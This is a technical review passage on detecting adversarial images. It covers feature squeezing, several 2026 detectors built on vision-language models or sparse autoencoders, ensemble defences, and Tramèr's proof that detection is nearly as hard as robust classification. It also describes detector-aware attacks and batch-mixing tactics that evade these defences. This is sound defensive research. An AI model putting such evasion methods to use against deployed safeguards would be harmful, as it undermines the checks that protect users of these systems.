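A third kind of detector makes small changes to the input and checks whether the prediction holds. *Feature Squeezing* is the origin of the best-known version. It runs the classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colour levels, and on a smoothed copy in which each pixel takes a value computed from other pixels, and compares the three sets of class probabilities (the softmax outputs). The score is the larger of two gaps:

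score(x) = max( ‖p(x) − p(x_colour)‖₁ , ‖p(x) − p(x_smooth)‖₁ )

The L1 gap is the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities in the two predictions. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and 2 when each puts all its probability on a different class. The detector rejects the image if the score exceeds a threshold, which the defender can set from clean images alone.

Here is an invented example with three classes, in which both images show a cat:

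| Image | Cat | Dog | Truck | L1 gap from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, original | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | – |
| Clean, fewer colours | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Clean, smoothed | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Attacked, original | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | – |
| Attacked, fewer colours | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Attacked, smoothed | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 1.34 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector accepts the clean image, which scores 0.12, and rejects the attacked one, which scores 1.34. Colour reduction alone would have missed the attack, since its gap is only 0.42, but the detector uses the larger gap. If the attack had been stable enough that the smoothed copy gave 0.12, 0.82 and 0.06, and the colour-reduced copy something similar, the attacked image would have scored close to a clean one.

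Squeezing removes some of an attack's changes and enlarges others. Reducing colour depth from eight bits to three leaves 8 levels, about 36 apart on the 0–255 scale. A change from 150 to 158 disappears because both values round to 146, but a change from 124 to 132 grows because 124 rounds to 109 and 132 rounds to 146. The changes in the squeezed copy therefore differ from those the attacker chose, and the method relies on the wrong label surviving squeezing less often than the right one.

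*Feature Squeezing* reports detection rates of 98% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with false positive rates of around 5%. The tests covered eleven static attacks, several of which used distance measures other than L-infinity. The paper describes robustness to attackers who know about the detector as needing more work, and other researchers soon designed attacks that took the detector into account.

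### Four detectors from 2026

More recent detectors use the same three ideas with better measurements. Three of the four below take these measurements from vision-language models, which process images and text together. One such model, CLIP, turns an image or a caption into a list of numbers called an embedding, and is trained to place the embeddings of matching images and captions close together. Cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction.

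Krakover and colleagues' detector, A4D, uses CLIP to measure how similar an image is to ten captions describing a damaged picture, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". It rescales each similarity by its mean and spread over 200 clean images, then combines the ten into one score. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination that varies most among the clean images. A4D does not need the classifier under attack, and no part of it trains on attacked images.

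In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) defend CLIP-style models used as classifiers. They compare the image with 70 general captions, none of which mentions damage, in seven categories such as animal, vehicle and food. They then reduce the 70 similarities to 43 numbers. Some of these summarise each category. Others measure whether related captions get similar values, how far the image is from clean ones by a Mahalanobis formula, and how much the similarities change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or altered in contrast. A small network trained on clean and attacked images turns the 43 numbers into a score, so the detector combines all three older ideas.

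*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduces a detector called SAEgis. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activations with a few features from a long list, then try to rebuild the activations from those features. In SAEgis, the list has 32,768 features, of which 64 may be active at once. The researchers inserted the autoencoders into Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, an open vision-language model, and trained them on 500,000 ordinary samples. They then compared 800 clean images with 100 attacked ones and picked the 256 features whose activity rose most under attack. To judge a new image, SAEgis counts how many of the 256 features are active in each part of the image and averages the counts. It rejects the image if the average is above the 98th percentile for 100 other clean images, which sets a target false positive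 rate of 2%.

The fourth detector, described in *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), tests a batch of new images together by comparing their activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer with those of a clean reference set. Its first statistic is the squared difference between the spreads of the two sets. A kernel gives each pair of images a similarity between 0 and 1, and the spread V of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between its members. If the average similarity is 0.60 for the clean images and 0.75 for the batch, the spreads are 0.40 and 0.25, and the statistic is 0.0225.

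The second statistic measures how stable the activations are under noise. USAD adds random noise to each image several times and computes a covariance matrix of the resulting activations. It then checks whether the matrices from the batch are more like each other than like those from the clean set. USAD combines the two statistics with a Mahalanobis-type formula, using their covariance over repeated samples of clean images.

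To set the threshold, the test pools the batch with the clean set, repeatedly splits the pool at random and recomputes the combined statistic each time. If the batch is clean, the real split is no different from the random ones, so its statistic exceeds 95% of theirs at most 5% of the time. This gives a proven limit on false alarms without needing any attacked images. The proof doesn't limit the number of missed attacks for any given batch size.

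The main results against static attacks are as follows. The row for SAEgis uses a version that combines three layers of the model.

| Source | Images and attack | Epsilon | Was the attack used in training? | False positive rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakover and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | 8/255 | No, but it informed design choices | Not reported | AUC 0.998 |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.04 | Yes | 5% | Catches 92.9% |
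| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 0.04 | No, PGD only | Not reported | AUC 0.978 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* | Natural images, FOA-Attack | Not stated | Yes | Target 2%, measured 1% | Catches 100 of 100 |
| Zhou and colleagues | CIFAR-10, PGD, batches of 10 | 4/255 | No | 5% per batch | Flags all fully attacked batches |

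### How far the new results carry

The AutoAttack figure for A4D is for Wide-ResNet. A4D's AUC against DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, two L2 attacks that search for very small changes, was only about 0.78 on that classifier and about 0.63 on ConvNeXt-Tiny. Krakover and colleagues found that these two attacks concentrate their changes along the edges of objects, while the changes made by the other attacks look more like noise, to which CLIP is sensitive.

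They call the method zero-shot, which is true of its scoring but less true of its design. They chose the captions by hand, based on how well each one worked on validation images. The wording matters a great deal, since "A noisy image" was almost useless against every attack. They also used attacked images to choose principal component analysis over taking the mean, maximum or minimum. For all seven attacks, the validation figures for that choice are identical to the main results for one of their four classifiers, which suggests that the validation and test images were not separate. A new attack might therefore do better against A4D than these scores imply.

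In a more direct test on unfamiliar attacks, Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their detector on PGD alone and tested it on four other attacks, with three datasets and three models. The AUC never fell below 0.90. One of the four attacks warps the image instead of adding to each pixel value, so the detector was detecting more than PGD's signature. Most of the improvement over the category summaries came from the old idea of checking stability. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, at a 5% false positive rate, the category summaries alone caught 74.1% of attacks, adding stability raised this to 88.3%, and using all 43 numbers raised it to 92.9%. A much simpler detector, using only the model's confidence in its top label, was sometimes just as good. On Tiny-ImageNet with one of the models, its AUC against PGD was 0.994, compared with 0.982 for the response profile. But on CIFAR-10 against the Carlini–Wagner attack,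 its AUC was only 0.704, compared with 0.996.

The weak point of SAEgis is its false positive rate. It was tested on three attacks from research on misleading commercial vision-language models, which make an image on one model in the hope that it will transfer to another. With features picked using the oldest attack, SSA-CWA, the three-layer version still caught 99 of 100 photographs attacked with a newer one, M-Attack. Changing the kind of image caused more trouble. When the features and threshold came from medical images and the test used natural images, SAEgis caught all 100 FOA-Attack images, but its precision (the share of alarms that are real) was 81.9%. That is about 22 false alarms among 100 clean images, when the target was 2%. A threshold set on clean images limits false alarms only if later clean images are similar to them.

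USAD's results look the strongest. It flagged every attacked batch of ten images at half the usual epsilon, but attacks are easier to detect in a batch than in a single image. Suppose a detector catches only 30% of attacked images and has a false positive rate of 0.5%. If its errors are independent, it will raise at least one alarm in 97% of batches of ten attacked images and in about 5% of clean batches. A detector can therefore score almost perfectly on batches and poorly on single images. An alarm on a batch also doesn't show which images to reject. USAD tests only whether two sets of images differ, and Zhou and colleagues note that harmless changes in the inputs may also set it off.

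An attacker can also mix adversarial images with clean ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this with batches of 50, again under PGD at 4/255. USAD flagged 90.0% of batches in which 60% of the images were clean, but only 35.0% when 80% were clean. The spread statistic alone flagged 77.8% of the batches that were 80% clean. One adversarial image is enough for many purposes, and an attacker who sends it among many clean ones would be very hard to catch this way.

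The designers of A4D and SAEgis have not tested them against a detector-aware attack, but the other two detectors have been tested this way by theirs. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far added the detector to the attacker's objective, the response profile's AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from about 0.99 or more in static tests to 0.824 under PGD, 0.786 under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.769 under the warping attack. At that level, the detector scores a random clean image as more suspicious than a random attacked one about a fifth of the time. The older measures did worse under separate attacks made by the same rules, with average AUCs of 0.693 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.689 for kernel density and 0.656 for LID.

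To test USAD, Zhou and colleagues modified PGD to raise the classifier's loss while lowering the test statistic. At an epsilon of 4/255, USAD flagged 81.8% of attacked batches of ten images, down from 100%, and 100% of those with 30. Detection with the spread statistic alone fell from 100% to 18.6% on batches of ten, so the best signal against the static attack was also the easiest to suppress. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the attacker finds it harder to make an image stable under noise while keeping the wrong label. Every image in the test batches was adversarial. An attacker who both lowered the statistic and mixed clean images into the batch would presumably do better than with either method alone.

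## The view that several models or detectors together are stronger

USAD did much better against a detector-aware attack when it used both of its statistics than when it used the spread statistic alone. Defenders who use ensembles hope for the same effect more generally, because one component may detect an adversarial image that another misses.

They have combined detection with ensembles in three main ways. They can run several classifiers and reject an image when the classifiers disagree. They can attach several detectors to one classifier and let any of them reject. Or they can put a detector in front of an ensemble of classifiers, which then labels only what the detector accepts. Each combination fails under different conditions:

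| Combination | An attack succeeds when | The system loses a clean image when |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that must agree | Enough classifiers give the same wrong label | Too few agree, or they agree on a wrong label |
| Detectors that can each reject | Every detector accepts and the classifier is wrong | Any detector raises a false alarm, or the classifier is wrong |
| A detector, then an ensemble | The detector accepts and the ensemble's combined label is wrong | The detector raises a false alarm, or the combined label is wrong |

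### How much a second detector adds

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of the attacks that change the label. An attack gets past the pair only if both miss it:

joint miss rate = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first does)

If two detectors each miss 10% of adversarial images and their misses are independent, the second misses 10% of the images that the first misses, and the joint miss rate is 1%. If both miss the same images, the joint rate stays at 10% and the second detector adds nothing. If the second misses 40% of the images that the first misses, the joint rate is 4%.

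If a pair of detectors rejects every image that either one flags, it raises fewer false alarms when both err on the same clean images. If each detector rejects 5% of clean images, the pair rejects 5% when the false alarms fall on the same images, 9.75% when they are independent, and 10% when they never coincide. The ideal pair would miss different attacks but raise false alarms on the same clean images, and there is no obvious reason why real detectors should do both.

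The comparison is also unfair because the pair rejects 9.75% of clean images and the single detector rejects only 5%. To bring the pair back to about 5%, the defender has to raise both thresholds until each detector rejects only about 2.5% of clean images, and each will then miss more attacks. If each now misses 15% of attacks and the misses are independent, the pair misses 2.25%, which is still much better than the single detector's 10%. If both detectors miss the same attacks, the pair misses 15%, which is worse. The pair matches the single detector when the second detector misses two-thirds of the attacks that the first one misses.

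Adding more detectors makes both effects larger. Five independent detectors with the original rates would miss one attack in 100,000 but reject 22.6% of clean images. A vote can reduce both errors. If the system rejects an image only when at least two of three detectors raise an alarm, independent errors give a miss rate of 2.8% and a false positive rate of 0.7%. But if exactly two of the three detectors miss each attack that gets through, the miss rate can reach 15%, higher than for any single detector.

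All of these rates were measured on a fixed set of attacked images, whereas a real attacker chooses the images. Under an L-infinity bound, the system is secure on a particular picture only if no single image within epsilon of it deceives every member. A pair of detectors could be safe on that picture even if thousands of permitted images deceived each one, as long as no image deceived both. A static attack tries very few of the permitted images, so a low overlap between the detectors' errors in a test is weak evidence that no image deceives both.

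### Classifiers that know different classes

Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, started from the observation that attacks tend to push images of a given class towards only a few wrong labels. They made FGSM copies of 5,000 training images, 500 from each class, and counted the wrong labels each class received. For each class, they then split the ten labels into two groups, one with the most common wrong labels, enough to cover at least 80% of that class's errors, and one with the rest. For each group, a separate network, called a specialist, trains only on the classes in that group. On CIFAR-10 this gives 20 specialists, and a generalist trained on all ten classes brings the total to 21.

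Every class belongs to one group in each of the ten splits, so ten specialists and the generalist can predict it, and it can receive at most 11 votes. If a class gets all 11, the system averages the probabilities from those 11 networks. Otherwise it averages the probabilities from all 21. It rejects the image if the highest average is below a threshold. Abbasi and Gagné found that this average was below 0.5 for most mislabelled attacked images.

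A threshold of 0.5 works because it comes very close to requiring a unanimous vote from the 11 networks trained on the class. Suppose a class gets ten of its 11 votes. The ten specialists not trained on the class give it almost no probability, the one network that votes for another class gives it at most 0.5, and the other ten give it at most 1 each. The average over all 21 networks is then at most about 10.5/21, or 0.5.

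To succeed, an attacker must get the generalist and ten specialists to vote for the same wrong class. This is easier because some of those specialists never learned the true class. They would mislabel even the clean image, so the attacker only has to influence which wrong label they give.

The tests did not include an attacker who tried this. Abbasi and Gagné made their attacked images on a separate network, using FGSM, DeepFool and an older attack by Szegedy and colleagues, and relied on those images also fooling the ensemble. They did not state an L-infinity bound. At a threshold of 0.5, the specialists let through far fewer errors than an ensemble of five generalists with different random starting weights. On CIFAR-10, however, the specialists also gave low confidence to some clean images that they had labelled correctly. The paper reports its results as curves and gives no bypass rate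 at a fixed false positive rate.

### Training classifiers to disagree

In the specialist ensemble, disagreement comes from what each network has seen. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, made it part of the training objective. They trained N networks together to minimise this loss:

J = −(1/N) · Σₙ ln pₙ(y | x) + λ · average over pairs (n, m) of p⃗ₙ(x̃) · p⃗ₘ(x̃)

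The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the clean image x, averaged over the networks. The second term takes the dot product of two networks' class probabilities on x̃, a copy of the image with random noise added to every value. With two classes, predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) give a dot product of 0.74, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) give 0.26. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalises agreement on noisy copies. The penalty applies even when the networks agree on the right label. Bagnall and colleagues accepted this because they wanted the networks to react differently to any altered image.

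The system measures disagreement by rank voting. Each network gives rank 0 to its most likely label, 1 to the next, and so on. The system adds up the ranks for each label, and the lowest total is the disagreement score. If three of five networks rank "cat" first, one ranks it second and one third, the total for "cat" is 3. On CIFAR-10, the system used five networks and rejected images with scores above 5, so it would accept this image. It then chooses the label with the highest summed probability.

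Bagnall and colleagues tested the ensemble at an epsilon of 0.03, just under the usual 8/255, against an attacker who knew all its parameters. The attacks were FGSM and the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without a random start. In some tests the attacker raised only the classification loss, and in others also the agreement term, so that the networks would agree on a wrong label. The last column below is derived from the two before it.

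| CIFAR-10 images | Flagged | Accuracy on accepted images | Accepted with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.6% | 83.9% | 15.4% |
| FGSM, classification loss only | 99.8% | 13.6% | 0.2% |
| Basic iterative, classification loss only | 48.8% | 2.0% | 50.2% |
| Basic iterative, agreement weighted 0.27 | 27.1% | 32.2% | 49.4% |
| Basic iterative, agreement weighted 1 | 7.9% | 59.4% | 37.4% |

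The detector-aware attack cut the detection rate from 48.8% to 27.1%, but it did not get more wrong labels past the detector, because optimizing for agreement left more images with the right label. The simpler iterative attack had already produced undetected wrong labels on half of the images, so robust accuracy with detection was below 50% with or without the detector-aware attack.

The near-perfect result against FGSM is also less impressive because Bagnall and colleagues chose the strength of the training noise partly by how well the ensemble detected FGSM. Their headline figure, 68.1% detection of the Carlini–Wagner attack, is weak evidence about detection under an L-infinity bound. Those images had a mean L2 distance of 2.3 from the originals, and no attack within a bound of 8/255 can exceed 1.74. The ensemble also flagged 39.2% of images with harmless random noise of up to 0.02, which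 would be a problem for a system that has to accept noisy photographs.

Mahmood and colleagues developed buffer-zone defences, in which networks disagree because their inputs differ. Each network receives the image after its own fixed transformation, such as a different resizing, and the system gives a label only if the networks agree on it. The buffer zone is the region between two classes where they disagree. An attacker has to move the image all the way across this zone with one set of changes that survives every transformation. The system also gives no label to clean images that fall in the zone. If each network is right on 95% of clean images and their errors are independent, four networks are all right on 81% and eight on 66%. Accuracy would fall less if the errors coincided, but networks that err together on clean images may also do so on attacked ones.

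### Combining altered copies with several models

*Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (Wei and Liu, 2020) proposes XEnsemble, which uses both altered copies of the image and different networks. On CIFAR-10 it protects a DenseNet classifier whose accuracy is 94.8%. To clean the image, XEnsemble smooths one copy with a median filter, rotates another by 12 degrees and smooths a third by averaging similar patches. It sends the copies to the DenseNet and to a team of verifiers, which are ResNet classifiers of different depths, and compares the predictions by L1 distance, as feature squeezing does. If the predictions agree closely enough, XEnsemble outputs the agreed label, which may correct the DenseNet's mistake. Otherwise, it flags the image.

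Wei and Liu chose the verifiers by a statistic called kappa, which is 1 when two models always agree and near 0 when they agree no more than chance. Their best team of three had an average kappa of 0.430, and their random comparison team had 0.435. The best team did better against most attacks, but the difference in kappa was small and there were only 100 images per attack, so this is weak evidence that choosing by kappa gives stronger teams.

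Wei and Liu's success rate adds the images that XEnsemble labels correctly to those that it flags. Their attacks were static, and the bounds were much smaller than 8/255:

| Images | Labelled correctly | Flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 88.8% | 5.6% (by subtraction) | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, epsilon 0.0156 | 78% | 15% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, basic iterative, epsilon 0.008 | 85% | 14% | 99% |
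| CIFAR-10, PGD, epsilon not stated | 89% | 6% | 95% |
| ImageNet, clean | 71.5% | 17.5% | 90% |
| ImageNet, FGSM, epsilon 0.0078 | 78% | 18% | 96% |

The rows for clean images also count flagged images as successes. Under Tramèr's definition, rejecting a clean image is an error, so XEnsemble's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 88.8%, six points below the DenseNet's. On ImageNet, XEnsemble flagged clean and attacked images at almost the same rate. This comparison is rough because the attacked images all came from pictures that the protected classifier had labelled correctly. Still, most of the benefit seems to come from the other models labelling images correctly because the attack did not transfer to them, and relatively little from detection.

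Another test by Wei and Liu supports this reading. They used versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, with no fixed epsilon, against the models without the cleaned copies. When the attacker knew only the DenseNet, the system stopped 96.2% of attacks on average. When the attacker also knew two of the five verifiers, it stopped 84.2% if it drew a new team for every image and 60.5% if the team was fixed. When the attacker knew all five, it stopped none, whether or not the team changed.

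A defender can add a second model with fewer resources by training a student network to copy the classifier's outputs on clean images, then flagging images on which the two networks' outputs differ greatly. This works only if the student's outputs stay close to the classifier's on clean images and differ from them on attacked ones. A student with the same architecture may well share the classifier's weaknesses, which is a reason to use a different kind of model.

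### Patterns of votes

Disagreement between networks is a weaker signal when there are only two classes, because every network that an attack fools must give the same wrong label. In *Adversarial Detection by Approximation of Ensemble Boundary* (2022, published in *Neurocomputing* in 2025), Windeatt therefore looks at which networks vote together. The ensemble has 21 small networks that differ only in their random starting weights and in dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

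The method writes each vote as −1 or +1. A first-order score adds up the votes, each weighted by how well that network's votes matched the correct class. A second-order score also includes the product of every pair of votes (210 pairs for 21 networks), weighted by how well that product matched the class. The weights are called Walsh coefficients. The detector uses either the second-order score or the change from first to second order, and accepts an image if the value is above a threshold. Windeatt hypothesises that attacks exploit places where the ensemble's decision boundary curves sharply, and that the scores behave differently there than for clean images.

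Windeatt tested the detector on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as dog and cat, with five static attacks that included PGD and FGSM. For FGSM and the basic iterative method, epsilon was 20, presumably on the 0–255 scale, which is two and a half times the usual bound. At the best threshold for each case, the detector accepted 89–93% of clean images on average and rejected the same share of attacked ones. A detector that used only the size of the majority averaged 67–81%. The tests counted only attacked images that had fooled the majority vote, so the 7–11% that the detector accepted were successful bypasses. The false positive rate was similar.

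Windeatt chose those thresholds on the test images, which usually makes a detector look better than it is. The effect may be small here. For dogs and cats under DeepFool, the best threshold accepted 87% of clean images and rejected 87% of attacked ones, while one set on training images accepted 85% and rejected 92%. Nobody had tried a detector-aware attack, which is a larger gap, and Windeatt wrote in the January 2024 version that the defence could not yet be called effective. Windeatt also suggests attacking it with a loss that covers every classifier in the ensemble.

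### Joining detectors

If any detector can reject, each one needs its own threshold, and the system ignores how close the others came to an alarm. A defender can instead learn how much weight to give each score. Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, did this with a system called ENAD. It combines Mahalanobis distance, local intrinsic dimensionality and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around clean examples and measures which side of it a new image falls on. All three use the classifier's activations. Logistic regression turns the scores s₁, s₂ and s₃ into a probability of attack:

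p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃)))

Training on clean and attacked images sets the weights w and the constant b. The resulting rule can disagree with one that rejects an image whenever any detector raises an alarm. With weights of 1, a constant of −4, and an alarm threshold of 2 for each separate detector, an image that scores 1.5 on all three sets off no alarms, but ENAD's formula gives it a 62% probability of attack. An image that scores 2.2, 0.3 and 0.2 sets off one detector, but the formula gives it only a 21% probability. The learned rule can therefore catch attacks that produce moderate scores on several detectors, and low scores on the other detectors can outweigh a single false alarm. They can also outweigh a single correct alarm, which gives an attacker who knows the weights another way to evade detection.

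ENAD did better than the separate detectors and other methods in most test settings. The sets of attacks that its three components caught overlapped only partly, so combining them should help. But its performance dropped sharply on some attacks that were missing from the training data, as expected if the best weights differ between attacks. The tests were static and did not fix an epsilon, so they don't give a robust accuracy at 8/255. The response-profile detector of Vashagh and Razavi-Far, which also learns to combine several measurements, lost much less performance on unfamiliar attacks.

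Nesti, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples by Input Transformations, Defense Perturbations, and Voting*, combined three detectors by majority vote. Each detector is paired with a different ImageNet classifier and compares that classifier's prediction for the image with its prediction for a transformed copy. The system rejects the image if at least two detectors raise an alarm. Nesti and colleagues considered an image made to fool one network a minor threat, because the other two outvote it. They therefore tested the system with images that fool all three at once, which is the right kind of test for an ensemble. An attacker can make such images by minimising the sum of the three classifiers' losses. Their attacks limited L2 distance, so the results do not apply directly to an L-infinity bound.

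### Screening images before an ensemble

Putting a detector in front of an ensemble has received less attention. Bagnall and colleagues suggested a related design but left it for later work. Their ensemble would only screen the images, and a separate, perhaps stronger classifier would label them.

There is a good argument for screening because detectors and adversarially trained classifiers tend to fail on different attacks. Detectors often miss small changes. For example, the detector that Gong and colleagues trained at an epsilon of 0.03 missed almost every attack at 0.01. Adversarially trained classifiers cope best with small changes, so a detector could remove images with large changes and leave those with small ones to an ensemble of these classifiers.

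The attacker can respond by choosing a strength in between, because epsilon is only a maximum. The rates in this example are invented, and the fourth column assumes that the two parts fail independently at each strength:

| Largest change | Detector misses | Ensemble mislabels | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, with the most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 4/255 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
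| 6/255 | 15% | 40% | 6% | 15% |
| 8/255 | 2% | 55% | 1.1% | 2% |

Testing only full-strength attacks would give a failure rate of 1.1% or 2%. An attacker who uses 4/255 throughout succeeds on 10–20% of images, and one who picks the best strength for each image may do better. Even 20% is far below the 55% for the ensemble alone, so on these numbers the detector is well worth having if its false alarm rate is acceptable.

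## The view that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Defenders add detectors largely because rejecting an attacked image seems easier than labelling it correctly. In 2022 Tramèr proved that, given unlimited computing time, the advantage is at most a factor of two in epsilon, because any detector robust at epsilon can be turned into a classifier equally robust at half of epsilon.

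For example, a detector with 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 yields a classifier with at least 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr knew of, trained without outside data, had about 79% at 4/255. A claim to have built such a detector is therefore as doubtful as a claim to have beaten the classification record by 11 points.

### From a detector to a classifier

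In this argument, "detector" means the whole system, including the classifier it protects. The new classifier runs the detector on an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered. If the detector accepts x̂, the new classifier outputs the detector's label. If the detector rejects x̂, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the detector's label for that image. If no such image exists, it guesses a label.

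The proof needs only the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′)

Under L-infinity distance, if each value in x̂ is within 4 steps of its value in x, and each value in x′ is within 4 steps of its value in x̂, then each value in x′ is within 8 steps of its value in x.

When the detector succeeds at ε on a clean image x with correct label y, it accepts x and labels it y, and every image within ε of x gets either the label y or a rejection. An attacker moves x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away.

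- If the detector accepts x̂, its label is y, because x̂ is within epsilon of x.
- If the detector rejects x̂, the search is certain to find an accepted image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂.
- The search may find some other accepted image x′ instead of x. But x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is also y.

The classifier therefore labels every image within ε/2 of x correctly. This holds for every x on which the detector succeeds, so the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least the detector's robust accuracy with detection at ε. Clean accuracy doesn't fall, because the classifier gives the same label as the detector on every clean image that the detector accepts.

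The proof does not depend on how the detector works, and it also holds for L2 distance. It does not cover adversarial patches, where the attacker can change one small region by any amount. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, and Tramèr notes that this measure violates the triangle inequality.

### Two images and the point between them

Suppose a clean picture of a cat and a clean picture of a dog are 32/255 apart. One pixel value is 100 in the cat picture and 132 in the dog picture, and no other value differs by more. The image halfway between them has a value of 116 at that position and is within 16/255 of both originals, so an attacker with an epsilon of 16/255 can reach it from either one. A classifier has to give this image one label, and that label must be wrong for at least one of the two originals.

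A detector can accept the two originals and reject everything between them, so attacks fail at every epsilon up to 31/255. At 32/255 the detector fails because the attacker can turn the cat picture into the dog picture, which the detector has to accept. With whole-number pixel values, robust detection is possible up to 31 steps, but robust classification is possible only up to 15. This difference is about as large as the theorem permits.

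The construction also works on this pair. If the attacker moves the cat picture 12 steps towards the dog picture, the detector rejects the result. A search with a radius of 15 steps then finds the cat picture, which is 12 steps away, but not the dog picture, which is 20 steps away, so the classifier answers "cat".

### The parallel with error-correcting codes

A similar rule holds for data sent over noisy channels. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in each three-bit message but can reliably correct only one. The only valid messages are 000 and 111, and it takes three flips to turn one into the other, so one or two flips always produce an invalid message. To correct it, the receiver can choose the nearest valid message. This works after one flip, since 010 is closer to 000 than to 111, but after two flips 000 may arrive as 011, which the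 receiver would wrongly correct to 111.

In Tramèr's argument, clean images correspond to valid messages and the attacker's changes to noise. The classifier works roughly like the receiver, which looks for a valid message nearby. The main practical difference is that the receiver has a list of valid messages, while the classifier has to do an enormous search, running the detector on one image at a time.

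### From a classifier to a detector

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a defender can build a detector robust at ε from a classifier robust at ε/2. The detector runs the classifier on the input x̂ and then searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an image with a different label. If it finds one, it rejects x̂, and otherwise it outputs the classifier's label.

Suppose the classifier gives the correct label y to every image within ε/2 of a clean image x. The detector then accepts x, because the search around x finds only the label y. If an attacker sends an image x̂ up to ε away from x, the image halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels it y. If the classifier gives x̂ any other label, the search can find this halfway image, and the detector rejects x̂.

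In this direction, the proof guarantees the detector's clean accuracy only up to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the detector accepts a clean image with the right label only if the classifier correctly classifies every image within ε/2 of it. With an exact search, the two accuracies are equal.

The loss of clean accuracy can be large. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) presented a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.76% accuracy on clean images and 74.97% under AutoAttack at 8/255. An exact search would turn it into a detector for attacks at 16/255, but with a clean accuracy of at most 74.97%. Of all clean images, at least 20.8% would be rejected even though the classifier had labelled them correctly, which few applications could tolerate.

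### What impossibility results imply for detectors

The first theorem implies that an impossibility result for classifiers at ε also applies to detectors at 2ε. Suppose someone proves that, on a certain task, no classifier with at least 95% clean accuracy can have more than 40% robust accuracy at ε. Then no detector with 95% clean accuracy can have more than 40% robust accuracy with detection at 2ε, because the construction would turn such a detector into a classifier that broke the proven limit at ε.

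In a worked example of this kind, Tramèr's paper prints ε/2 instead of 2ε. This must be a slip, because no classifier can be right on both the cat and dog pictures at ε = 16/255, but a detector easily handles ε/2 = 8/255 and fails only at 2ε = 32/255. The slip doesn't affect either theorem.

Tsipras and colleagues (2019) described tasks on which any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy, and detectors face the same tradeoff at twice the bound. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved that robust classification can require much more training data than ordinary classification. This result also carries over to detection, because the construction uses the trained detector as it is and needs no further data.

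Results about the computing time needed to learn a robust classifier do not carry over to detection. Garg and colleagues (2020) and Bubeck and colleagues (2018) constructed artificial tasks on which learning a robust classifier takes an infeasible amount of computation, under standard assumptions from cryptography. A robust detector might still be easy to learn on those tasks. This would not contradict their proofs, because the classifier derived from the detector would need a huge search.

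### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the first theorem to check 14 published detectors. For each one, he calculated the robust accuracy with detection at ε implied by the paper's results and compared it with the robust accuracy of a leading classifier at ε/2. Where a paper reported only separate error rates, he used his quick bound, which subtracts the false positive rate, the miss rate and the clean error from 100%. Raghuram and colleagues (2021), for example, reported a CIFAR-10 detector with a false positive rate of 20%, a miss rate of 19% and a clean error of 5%, against attacks with an L2 distance of up to 4. The implied robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%, while the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.

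For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier beat the best one he had for comparison. The results under an L-infinity bound come from detectors by Ma and Liu, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, and by Grosse, Roth, Lee, Li, Jha, Yu and their respective colleagues:

| Detector | Images | Epsilon | Implied robust accuracy with detection | Classifier's robust accuracy at half of epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
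| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| Ma and Liu | ImageNet | 2/255 | at least 68% | 55% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |
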